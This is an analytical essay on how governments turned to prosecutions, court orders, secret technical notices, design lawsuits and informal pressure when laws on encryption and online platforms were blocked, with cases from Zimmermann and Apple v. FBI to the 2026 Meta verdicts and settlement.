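The Senate clause of 1991 alarmed Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, who hurried to finish an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) before such a measure could become law. He gave it away, a friend put copies on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal prosecutors in California began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, a crime that carried a prison sentence.

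Prosecutors closed the three-year investigation in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason. The case had obvious difficulties, since he had not sent the program abroad himself and it was far from clear that posting software on an American computer counted as exporting it. By then the MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a printed book. The export rules did not cover books, and anyone overseas could scan the pages. If prosecutors hoped to discourage others, they had little success. PGP became one of the best-known encryption programs in the world, partly because of the publicity.

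The case is poor evidence that the government used prosecution as a substitute for a mandate, though it has become a symbol of the period. Prosecutors were enforcing an existing export law against what they saw as a breach, and no known document connects the investigation to the missing mandate. The investigation was crude, however, because a programmer could not have known in advance whether the law covered what Zimmermann did. The case never went to trial, so no court clarified the law.

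As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled first that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one.

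This ruling played a smaller part in ending the export controls than later accounts often claim. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion that September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed the suit in 2003 after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The panel's decision therefore binds no court. In 2000, another appeals court held in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

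The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could publish source code online after sending the government a notice. The litigation was one of several pressures behind the change. More than half the House had signed on to a bill to relax the controls, and the administration announced its own change in September 1999, before the House could vote. Foreign competition had also made the commercial case for relaxing the controls hard to rebut. Parts of the system survive. The Commerce Department, which took over encryption licensing in 1996, used its export powers against AI models in 2026.

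Congress would not pass an encryption mandate, and it was close to taking away the tool that officials had been using instead.

### One locked iPhone

In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police. The FBI's director, James Comey, campaigned for a legal remedy, but in October 2015 he told a Senate committee that the administration had decided not to seek legislation for the time being.

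In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers.

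Apple refused. The government argued that the order concerned one phone, which belonged to a dead terrorist's employer, and that the employer had consented to the search. Apple replied that the software would work on other phones, that police forces across the country would ask for it, and that a court could not use a general writ to impose a duty that Congress had considered and declined to create. On 29 February, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, accepted much of this last argument when he refused a similar request in a drug case. On 28 March, before the California court had ruled on Apple's objections, the government withdrew its request because an outside party had found a way into the phone.

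By the four checks, the Apple case is the clearest substitution in the history of encryption policy. The government decided not to seek a law four months before the order was issued. The case had at least partly the same aim as a law, because a victory would have obliged Apple to help with other phones. Evidence of motive also predates the case. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, wrote in an email that Congress was hostile to legislation but that this could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that FBI staff had not fully explored other ways into the phone before the government went to court, and that one official was unhappy when the case against Apple could not continue.

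The rival explanation, that the government was reacting to a shocking incident, also has merit. Investigators of a mass killing would try to open the phone under almost any law, and federal prosecutors had for years obtained All Writs Act orders, with Apple's cooperation, for older phones that the company could unlock. But while the attack explains why the FBI wanted to open this phone, it does not explain why the government chose to fight publicly for a new legal duty instead of searching longer for a technical way in.

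### Phone sellers and software developers

American prosecutors have had more success against people who sold encrypted phones to criminals. Vincent Ramos, the head of the Canadian company Phantom Secure, pleaded guilty in 2018 to running a criminal enterprise that helped drug traffickers, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. After his company closed, the FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone business, Anom, and read its customers' messages. Police in more than a dozen countries used those messages to arrest over 800 people in June 2021.

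Australia's experience is evidence against seeing these cases as a substitute for an encryption mandate, since a country with a mandate should have less use for such prosecutions. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets its agencies compel companies to give technical help with encrypted data, yet its police were still among the FBI's main partners in Anom. Ramos's crime was knowingly serving traffickers, which a government would want to punish whatever its rules on encryption.

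The recent prosecutions of privacy software developers are harder to defend. They concern cryptocurrency mixers, programs that pool or shuffle payments so that outsiders cannot trace them. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, who built a similar service called Samourai Wallet, pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy charge and were sentenced that November to five and four years in prison.

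The developers' main objection is that they never held their customers' money. In 2019, guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau had suggested that supplying such software did not by itself make someone a money transmitter. Bureau staff told prosecutors in the Samourai case much the same thing before the indictment, according to a letter that prosecutors later disclosed. Prosecutors answered that these defendants ran profitable services and knew that thieves and hackers were using them. That may justify the convictions, but it does not help developers know in advance which designs are legal.

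No one had blocked the Treasury from writing a clearer rule for digital assets, but officials used criminal law first. In April 2025 the Justice Department criticised this approach in a memorandum called "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", which told prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to impose regulatory frameworks on digital assets. Storm's trial still went ahead three months later, with one part of the licensing charge removed.

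### Telegram in France

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Investigating magistrates placed him under formal investigation on several charges. The most serious, complicity in running a platform that allowed illegal transactions by organised groups, carries up to ten years in prison. Others concerned child abuse images, drugs, fraud and a refusal to give the authorities information they had requested.

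In three of the charges, prosecutors accused Durov of providing encryption services, and of supplying and importing an encryption tool, without the declaration that French law requires. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a provider must make this declaration in advance to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, unless the product is exempt, for instance because it uses encryption only to check a user's identity. The requirement is the lightest of the French controls and does not oblige a company to weaken its encryption or hand over keys. Failing to declare is a minor offence compared with the other offences he was accused of.

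The cryptology charges are not a case of substitution, because a civil rule existed and prosecutors were enforcing it. They may have served mainly to add weight to the other charges. Most Telegram chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could have read them, and the central complaint was that it ignored lawful requests. Other developers still have reason to worry, because a paperwork offence that prosecutors seldom use can become serious when they attach it to a charge of complicity in organised crime.

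The arrest changed Telegram's behaviour without a trial. Within a month the company announced that it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025) quotes sources in organised-crime cases who said Telegram cooperated better with French judicial authorities after the arrest. Those sources have an interest in making the prosecution look useful, but the change in Telegram's published policy supports their account. Durov denies the accusations, though he has acknowledged a growing criminal presence on the platform.

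More than two years later, there is no verdict. French authorities decided on 10 November 2025 to fully lift Durov's travel ban, according to Bloomberg's *Telegram CEO's French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025). Magistrates questioned him for a fourth time, for six hours, in July 2026, and his lawyers said nothing had yet confirmed the charges, according to the Ukrainian outlet KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте* (2026).

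### Secret notices in the United Kingdom

Britain has the kind of statute the FBI wanted. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The required help can include removing encryption that the company has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review, which involves the commissioner and a board of technical experts, and can then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

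In early 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that February and went to the tribunal. A court filing reported by *Computer Weekly* described the notice as covering all iCloud data and applying to users worldwide. The filing rested on "assumed facts", which allow the tribunal to hear legal arguments without confirming what happened.

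The law's own safeguards do not seem to have narrowed the demand. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop it after talks with Washington. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a second order that September. Privacy International, one of the groups challenging the notice, believed the second order applied only to Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a new one in July 2026. If these reports are right, private pressure from the US government did more to limit the notice than the law's review procedure.

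Until November 2026 the British government would not confirm that any notice existed. Two members of the US Congress, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal asking for more openness. Their letter, quoted in the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), said Apple had told Congress that Britain allowed it to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not to discuss the details with Congress. On 19 November the judges ruled that confirming the notice's existence would not damage national security, and confirmed it themselves. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as quoted in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to Keenan and Basri, no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the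 government's wishes.

The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still cannot turn on the setting. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that existing users still have it, although Apple has told them they will eventually have to switch it off.

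Britain and the United States both tried to make Apple undo its own security. The British notice was issued under a detailed modern statute, while the American order of 2016 relied on a general power from 1789.

| | US court order, 2016 | UK notices, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard known in advance | No statute set out the duty | The power is public, but the notices are secret |
| Fit to the risk | One phone, though Apple could have reused the software | The first notice reportedly covered iCloud users worldwide |
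| Technical expertise | Both sides gave the court technical evidence | A judicial commissioner approves; technical experts advise if the company seeks a review |
| Hearing and court review | Public argument within weeks | A tribunal, partly in secret, with no ruling on lawfulness after nearly two years |
| Action before harm | No, it followed an attack | Yes |

The statute made the British tool less crude in some respects. It gives experts a formal role, provides a route of appeal and allows the tool to be used before a crime. But the American order was narrower, and the public could read it and the arguments against it within days. Legal authority establishes who may decide without ensuring that the standard is public or that the measure fits the risk. In the British case, Parliament provided for secrecy in the same Act that created the power.

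The government has a serious defence. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson says that such decisions "must be made by democratically elected governments and independent judges", not in company boardrooms. Elected legislators did create this power, which was not true of the power the FBI claimed in 2016. But voters cannot judge how ministers use a power if ministers will not admit to using it. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer, argues in the same article that a notice able to remove an encryption service from millions of people does not deserve the same secrecy as a live police operation. Parliament could require ministers to publish the general duties they impose on companies while keeping individual investigations secret.

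## Online platforms: criminal law and design lawsuits around legal immunity

Congress never gave officials the encryption mandate they wanted, and it went further for online platforms by passing a law that blocks most civil claims against them. That law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of something a user wrote. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook.

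Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The judge held Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post partly because the company screened posts for offensive language, as a publisher might. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason by protecting a service whether it leaves a post up or takes it down in good faith. Courts have read the protection broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online was immune even though a man had told the company about false posts that were bringing him death threats.

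Section 230 does not shield platforms from federal criminal charges, but it does block state criminal charges that conflict with it. Federal prosecutors can therefore charge a platform over conduct that state prosecutors often cannot charge and that victims cannot sue over.

The First Amendment is a firmer obstacle, because Congress cannot repeal it. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing indecent material to minors online, and in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. In 2024 it said a platform's choices about which posts to show are its own protected expression. States can still impose some restrictions. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The same year, a federal appeals court let most of a California law on "addictive feeds" stand, but blocked the part that would have hidden the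 number of "likes" from children.

Governments can therefore act against a platform over harm to its users only by using federal criminal law or by suing over something other than a user's post.

### Backpage and the 2018 sex-trafficking statute

Backpage was a classified advertising site and the largest online market for commercial sex in the United States. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the site from a suit by three women who said traffickers had advertised them there as minors. Later that year, California prosecutors charged its chief executive and its two founders with pimping, and a judge dismissed the charges for the same reason. Two weeks later the prosecutors filed new charges, including money laundering, and the money-laundering counts survived. This was substitution on a small scale, with the same officials using a different law against the same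 people over the same business.

Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which the president signed on 11 April 2018. The law made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the service involves five or more people or the operator recklessly disregards sex trafficking. FOSTA also removed Section 230 as a defence to certain state prosecutions and civil suits over trafficking. According to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), supporters said the law would give law enforcement tools to go after websites commonly used for commercial sex.

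Federal prosecutors, at least, already had the laws they needed. The FBI seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. Prosecutors charged its founders and several executives under older statutes on money laundering and on interstate business that promotes prostitution. The chief executive pleaded guilty. The case against the others took six years, during which one trial ended in a mistrial and one founder died by suicide. In 2023 a jury convicted the other founder, Michael Lacey, of a single count of money laundering and could not agree on most of the other counts. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and two former executives to ten years each.

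FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the law's use. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had used the new offence only once in three years, which they explained by saying that the law was new and that they had succeeded with other laws. Filter's *Federal Watchdog* recounts that case, the June 2020 indictment of the operator of CityXGuide.com, a site that had tried to take over Backpage's customers. It was one of at least 11 criminal cases that, by GAO's count, the Justice Department brought against people who ran such platforms between 2014 and 2020.

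The statute had a much larger effect on companies that prosecutors never charged. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements within two days of the Senate's vote in March 2018, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums where people discussed or arranged paid sex. Neither company could be sure what "facilitate" covered, and for Craigslist, a section of free advertisements did not justify risking a prison sentence. In 2023, five years after Craigslist closed the section, a federal appeals court read the offence narrowly, as a ban on aiding or abetting prostitution.

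### What happened to trafficking investigations and sex workers

GAO reports that after April 2018, many people who controlled platforms in this market moved them overseas. Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information, but the foreign sites were harder to reach. In a 2019 document cited by GAO, the FBI said its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had dropped significantly since the seizure of Backpage. This evidence is useful because the FBI had strong reason to present the seizure as a success. But GAO relied on case files and interviews with officials. It had no measure of how many people traffickers were exploiting before and after, and it could not separate the effects of two events that happened in the same week.

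Sex workers' own accounts come mainly from *Erased*, a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling. Of 98 people who answered online, 72% said they had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers also surveyed 38 people who worked mostly on the street and had less internet access. The samples were small, there was no comparison group, and the online sample came through activist networks that opposed the law. The survey shows that some people suffered losses, but its percentages are weak evidence about sex workers in general.

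In a working paper, the economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp used a stronger design on a related question. Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times from 2002, so they could compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet. They estimated that the section reduced killings of women by 10% to 17%, perhaps because sex workers could leave the street and screen clients. That effect is surprisingly large, given that sex workers are a small minority of women who are killed. The study makes it plausible that the closures caused harm, but it does not measure that harm because it covers the section's opening, years before FOSTA.

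There is decent evidence that FOSTA and the seizure made investigations harder, weaker evidence that they made sex work more dangerous, and no good evidence that they reduced trafficking.

### When a design is the company's own conduct

Section 230 protects a company from liability for what users post, so lawyers began to argue that a dangerous feature is a defect in the company's own product, like faulty brakes in a car. An early attempt failed in 2019, when a federal appeals court rejected a man's suit against the dating app Grindr. His former partner had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. The man blamed the app's lack of safety features, but the court attributed the harm to what the former partner had posted.

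*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) reached the opposite result. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and many young users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles an hour with the filter on and died when the car hit a tree. Two of the families sued Snap for negligent design. The appeals court held that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher of somebody else's information. Snap had made the filter itself, and it could meet its duty to design a safe product without checking or removing users' messages. Snap removed the filter a month after the ruling.

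A recommendation algorithm is harder to classify than a speedometer because it works by selecting users' posts. In 2024 one federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a choking "challenge" after the app's algorithm showed her a video of it. The court reasoned that Section 230 does not cover a platform's feed if the feed is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court had just suggested. Another appeals court ruled for Facebook in 2025 in a similar dispute over extremist posts. Platforms seem to want the feed treated as their own speech under the First Amendment and as other people's speech under Section 230. These positions may be compatible, since a newspaper's choice of which readers' letters to print is its own expression even though readers wrote the letters.

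Critics of the design theory also doubt that anyone can separate a feature from the posts it delivers. They argue that endless scrolling keeps a teenager awake only if the posts are attractive, so a suit over it is partly a suit over content. This is a good objection to many claims about feeds, but a weak one to claims about features such as Snap's filter or notifications sent at three in the morning.

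### The trials of 2026 in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. The jury found the companies negligent in designing their platforms and failing to warn of the risks. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million was compensation and half was punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total. The verdict did not require changes to either company's products. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied a new trial on 9 June and rejected the companies' Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing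 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over deceptive claims about safety and over public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably harms a right shared by the public. A jury heard the deception claim first. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The state had asked for about $2 billion. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury and on 6 August ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education.

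Much of the evidence came from Meta's own files. According to an internal document from June 2019, 26% of the accounts Meta recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that a feature suggesting new contacts was responsible for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors. These findings fit the design theory well because Meta's software recommended the contacts.

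The finding on mental health is easier to dispute. Biedscheid accepted that genes, family, poverty and violence also affect teenagers' mental health, but found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis in the state. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares this with pollution law, under which a factory is liable for its share of the smoke even if other factories also pollute. The comparison settles who should pay once a court knows that the smoke is harmful, but not how much of the rise in teenage depression came from Instagram, which researchers still disagree about.

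The judge rejected Section 230 as a defence to the nuisance claim, but it still limited what he would order. He did not restrict endless scrolling or automatic video playback, partly because changing how posts appear might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. He also thought restricting one company would put it at an unfair disadvantage. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as writing that such features "require legislative or executive branch action". KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, reports that he also believed a 1998 federal privacy law prevented him from ordering stricter age checks for young children.

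### The $17 billion settlement

Many other states had also sued Meta. A trial of claims by four of them began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas reached a separate agreement worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

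*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) sets out the terms, many of which resemble those in the New Mexico order.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $375 million penalty and $567 million fund | $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if rivals accept similar duties |
| Time limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Generally two hours a day |
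| Night | No push notifications, with some exceptions | Restricted access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| "Like" counts | Hidden from minors by default | Hidden from teenagers by default |
| Age checks | Proof of age from users who seem to be under 13 | A system to tell children, teenagers and adults apart within a year |
| Endless scrolling | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Oversight | Public reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor, whose reports the states must apparently keep confidential |

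The New Mexico order also bars romantic or sexual conversations between minors and Meta's AI chatbots, and forbids Meta to add end-to-end encryption to Instagram messages while the order lasts. The FBI failed for three decades to get a restriction of this kind from Congress, but a state judge imposed one as a remedy for nuisance. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal. According to PBS, the order sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the safeguards.

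Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states used the settlement to obtain speech restrictions that they could not have legislated. His best example is the rule on "like" counts. The appeals court blocked California's version in 2025, and a year later the state's attorney general got Meta to accept much the same rule. Meta had warned that it might face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so its consent was hardly free. Kosseff calls the deal jawboning, but the states applied this pressure through a public lawsuit, whereas officials have made other requests to platforms in private. A judge had already denied Meta's request to end the case before trial, and Meta could have waited for a verdict. Kosseff's stronger point is that Meta cannot give up the rights of its users, who took no part in the negotiations. Adults whom no state accused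 of anything may now have to show their age to use an account anonymously.

The dates only partly support the idea that the lawsuits were a substitute for blocked regulation. California sued in October 2023, before its legislature passed the rule on "like" counts and almost two years before the court blocked it. The states had started investigating Instagram in November 2021, weeks after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the company's research on teenagers. That scandal explains the timing of the suits better than Section 230, which dates from 1996, but Section 230 does explain their form. New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) says the complaint "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher" for this reason. Congress's failure to pass a child-safety law also mattered. The Senate approved one by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.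 Australia, which has no equivalent of the First Amendment, passed a law that has kept children under 16 off the main platforms since December 2025.

Torrez, too, seems to regard a lawsuit as second best. After winning, his department asked New Mexico's legislature to require age verification. The settlement depends on other companies accepting similar duties, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily. AEI, a think tank, puts the price for Google and TikTok at about $5.3 billion. Most rules apply to competitors from the start, but here the states have to persuade or sue each company.

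### A crime and a removal duty in one statute

Congress can still regulate platforms when it agrees on a narrow target. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 after a House vote of 409 to 2, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had a civil duty to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

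The Act avoids FOSTA's main fault because it separates the person who commits the offence from the company that hosts the image. A platform that receives a request knows which image is at issue and its deadline for acting, and its managers do not have to guess whether a category of lawful posts might put them in prison. But the Act also encourages platforms to remove lawful pictures, because it protects those that do so in good faith, penalises those that leave unlawful pictures up, and does not require anyone to hear from the person who posted the picture. A company with two days to decide will often delete a picture before establishing whether it is lawful. Congress could have reduced this problem with a right to contest removals, as copyright law provides.

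### Precision, and the case for immunity

Design lawsuits have produced more precise changes than criminal law has. Snap removed one dangerous filter and left the rest of its app alone. The New Mexico order bars the app from sending teenagers notifications at night, except for messages from their existing contacts. FOSTA, by contrast, led Craigslist to shut an entire section, most of which had nothing to do with trafficking. The prosecution of Backpage was better targeted than FOSTA because it concerned one company and what its managers knew, but it succeeded by closing the site.

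Much of this precision depended on who sued and what they asked for. The Los Angeles jury could only award damages, which leaves a company to guess which feature to change. The detailed rules came from one judge and from negotiations backed by a very large potential liability. They came after years of alleged harm, and no company could have predicted a limit of 90 hours a month from nuisance law. The sums may not matter much to Meta. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares the New Mexico total of $942 million with the company's profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and the share price barely moved. The changes are too recent for anyone to have measured whether they help teenagers.

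The case for Section 230 is that a company liable for its users' posts will remove lawful ones that look risky, as Craigslist did, because it earns almost nothing from any single post but could lose a great deal in a lawsuit over it. Immunity also lets a court dismiss a weak case before the expensive stages of a lawsuit, which matters most to small sites. A volunteer who runs a discussion forum cannot afford, as Meta can, lawyers for a six-week trial and software to estimate users' ages, and may close the forum after the first serious complaint.

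These are good reasons to keep immunity for users' posts, but much weaker reasons to protect software that recommends children to predators, since no user wrote that recommendation and the company can change it without silencing anybody. But plaintiffs can describe almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design, and a small site may have to pay for a trial to prove the description wrong. State suits against OpenAI, discussed later, raise the same problem in a new form, because a chatbot's words come from the company's product, not another user.

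## Online platforms: informal government pressure over content

The states' suits against Meta took years of public litigation, but an official who wants a post removed can just ask the platform. The platform may need that official's approval for a merger or support for keeping its immunity from lawsuits. Because it can delete posts under its own rules, it can comply without an order that a court could review. The user whose post disappears has no official decision to appeal and usually never learns of the request.

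Platforms have good reason to comply with informal government pressure. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), pointed out that they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust suits and rely on American diplomats when foreign governments threaten to regulate them. They also gain little by fighting over a single post. The Court reasoned similarly in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) that a paperback distributor who loses a few titles "is not likely to sustain sufficient economic injury" to go to court.

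### Persuasion and coercion

The *Bantam Books* case concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which the state legislature created in 1956. The commission could not ban anything. It sent distributors lists of publications that most of its members thought objectionable for readers under 18. It asked the distributors to cooperate, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and also sent the lists to the police. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices, and an officer usually visited soon after each one. The firm stopped taking orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops. By January 1960 the lists covered more than 100 publications, from *Playboy* to the novel *Peyton Place*.

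Rhode Island argued that the notices were only advice. The Court rejected this by eight votes to one, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. It held the scheme unconstitutional because publishers got no notice, hearing or court review before the commission listed their books. Justice John Harlan dissented, arguing that a distributor could have ignored the list and defended the book in court. A distributor could have done so, but it had little reason to risk a trial over a book it had not published. The majority still allowed officials to consult distributors privately if they genuinely meant to help them obey a valid law.

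In 2009 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, sued Craigslist over its advertisements for sex, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Efforts to pass a federal law against Backpage also failed, and Dart then looked for another approach, according to the magazine Reason. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official letterhead, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers pay for advertisements on Backpage. He mentioned the federal money-laundering statute and asked each company to name a contact within a week. Both companies stopped processing payments for the whole site, including its advertisements for flats and ordinary jobs.

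The technology blog Techdirt reported that a trial judge declined to stop Dart, reasoning that Dart had no legal authority over the card companies. Three appeals judges on the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015). They quoted a memo in which a member of Dart's staff had suggested giving the companies "reminders" of their potential liability. The judges held that Dart was free to say what he thought of Backpage but could not threaten legal sanctions, even if the threats were empty.

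This is unusually direct evidence of substitution. Dart wrote the letters after the lawsuit and the bill had failed, all three had much the same aim, and Dart himself connected the letters to the bill.

The Supreme Court restated the *Bantam Books* rule in May 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous decision for the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider how dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations.

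According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the law distinguishes trying to "convince" others from trying to "coerce" them. Judges look at the tone of a request, the official's regulatory power, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient took the request as a threat. The alleged offer to Lloyd's was the strongest part of the NRA's claim because it made enforcement of insurance law depend on whom a company did business with. Vullo's public letters, taken alone, look much more like persuasion.

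Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court dismissed its suit before trial in 2025. The court ruled that Vullo was protected from paying damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was illegal.

### What officials asked the platforms to do

*Murthy* began in May 2022, when Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials over their contacts with Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and other platforms. Five social media users joined the suit. The evidence concerned five parts of the government, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

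| Who | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Mainly 2021 | Pressed for the removal of posts and accounts about vaccines, for data and for stricter rules |
| Surgeon General | July 2021 | Publicly urged platforms to redesign recommendation algorithms and penalise repeat offenders |
| CDC | Mainly 2021 to March 2022 | Held meetings, flagged false claims about COVID-19 and gave examples |
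| FBI | Before the 2020 and 2022 elections | Warned of false voting information and foreign influence campaigns |
| CISA | Until mid-2022 | Forwarded other people's reports of false election claims |

The FBI and CISA were already meeting with the platforms before the 2020 election, during President Trump's first term. CISA typically told the companies that it would neither reward nor punish them for how they handled a report.

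White House staff were much more aggressive. One official told a platform to remove an account "immediately". Another wrote to Facebook that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Press officers publicly raised the possibility of antitrust reform and changes to Section 230. In July 2021 President Biden said the platforms were "killing people".

The courts never established how often the platforms complied. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023) that companies "often" met White House requests for removal, but gave no rate. Elvis Chan, an FBI agent, testified that platforms took down about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. After Biden's remark, Facebook asked how to "get back to a good place" with the White House, then acted against a group of prominent vaccine critics it had previously said were not breaking its rules. At other times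 it refused. When officials complained about a Tucker Carlson video on vaccines, Facebook replied that the video did not qualify for removal and limited its reach instead.

The Supreme Court thought the lower courts had exaggerated the government's influence. The trial judge had found that Twitter set up a "streamlined process for censorship requests" after the White House flooded it with demands. But the emails were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had merely pointed an official to a portal for reporting similar problems. Facebook had also announced stricter rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before White House staff contacted it.

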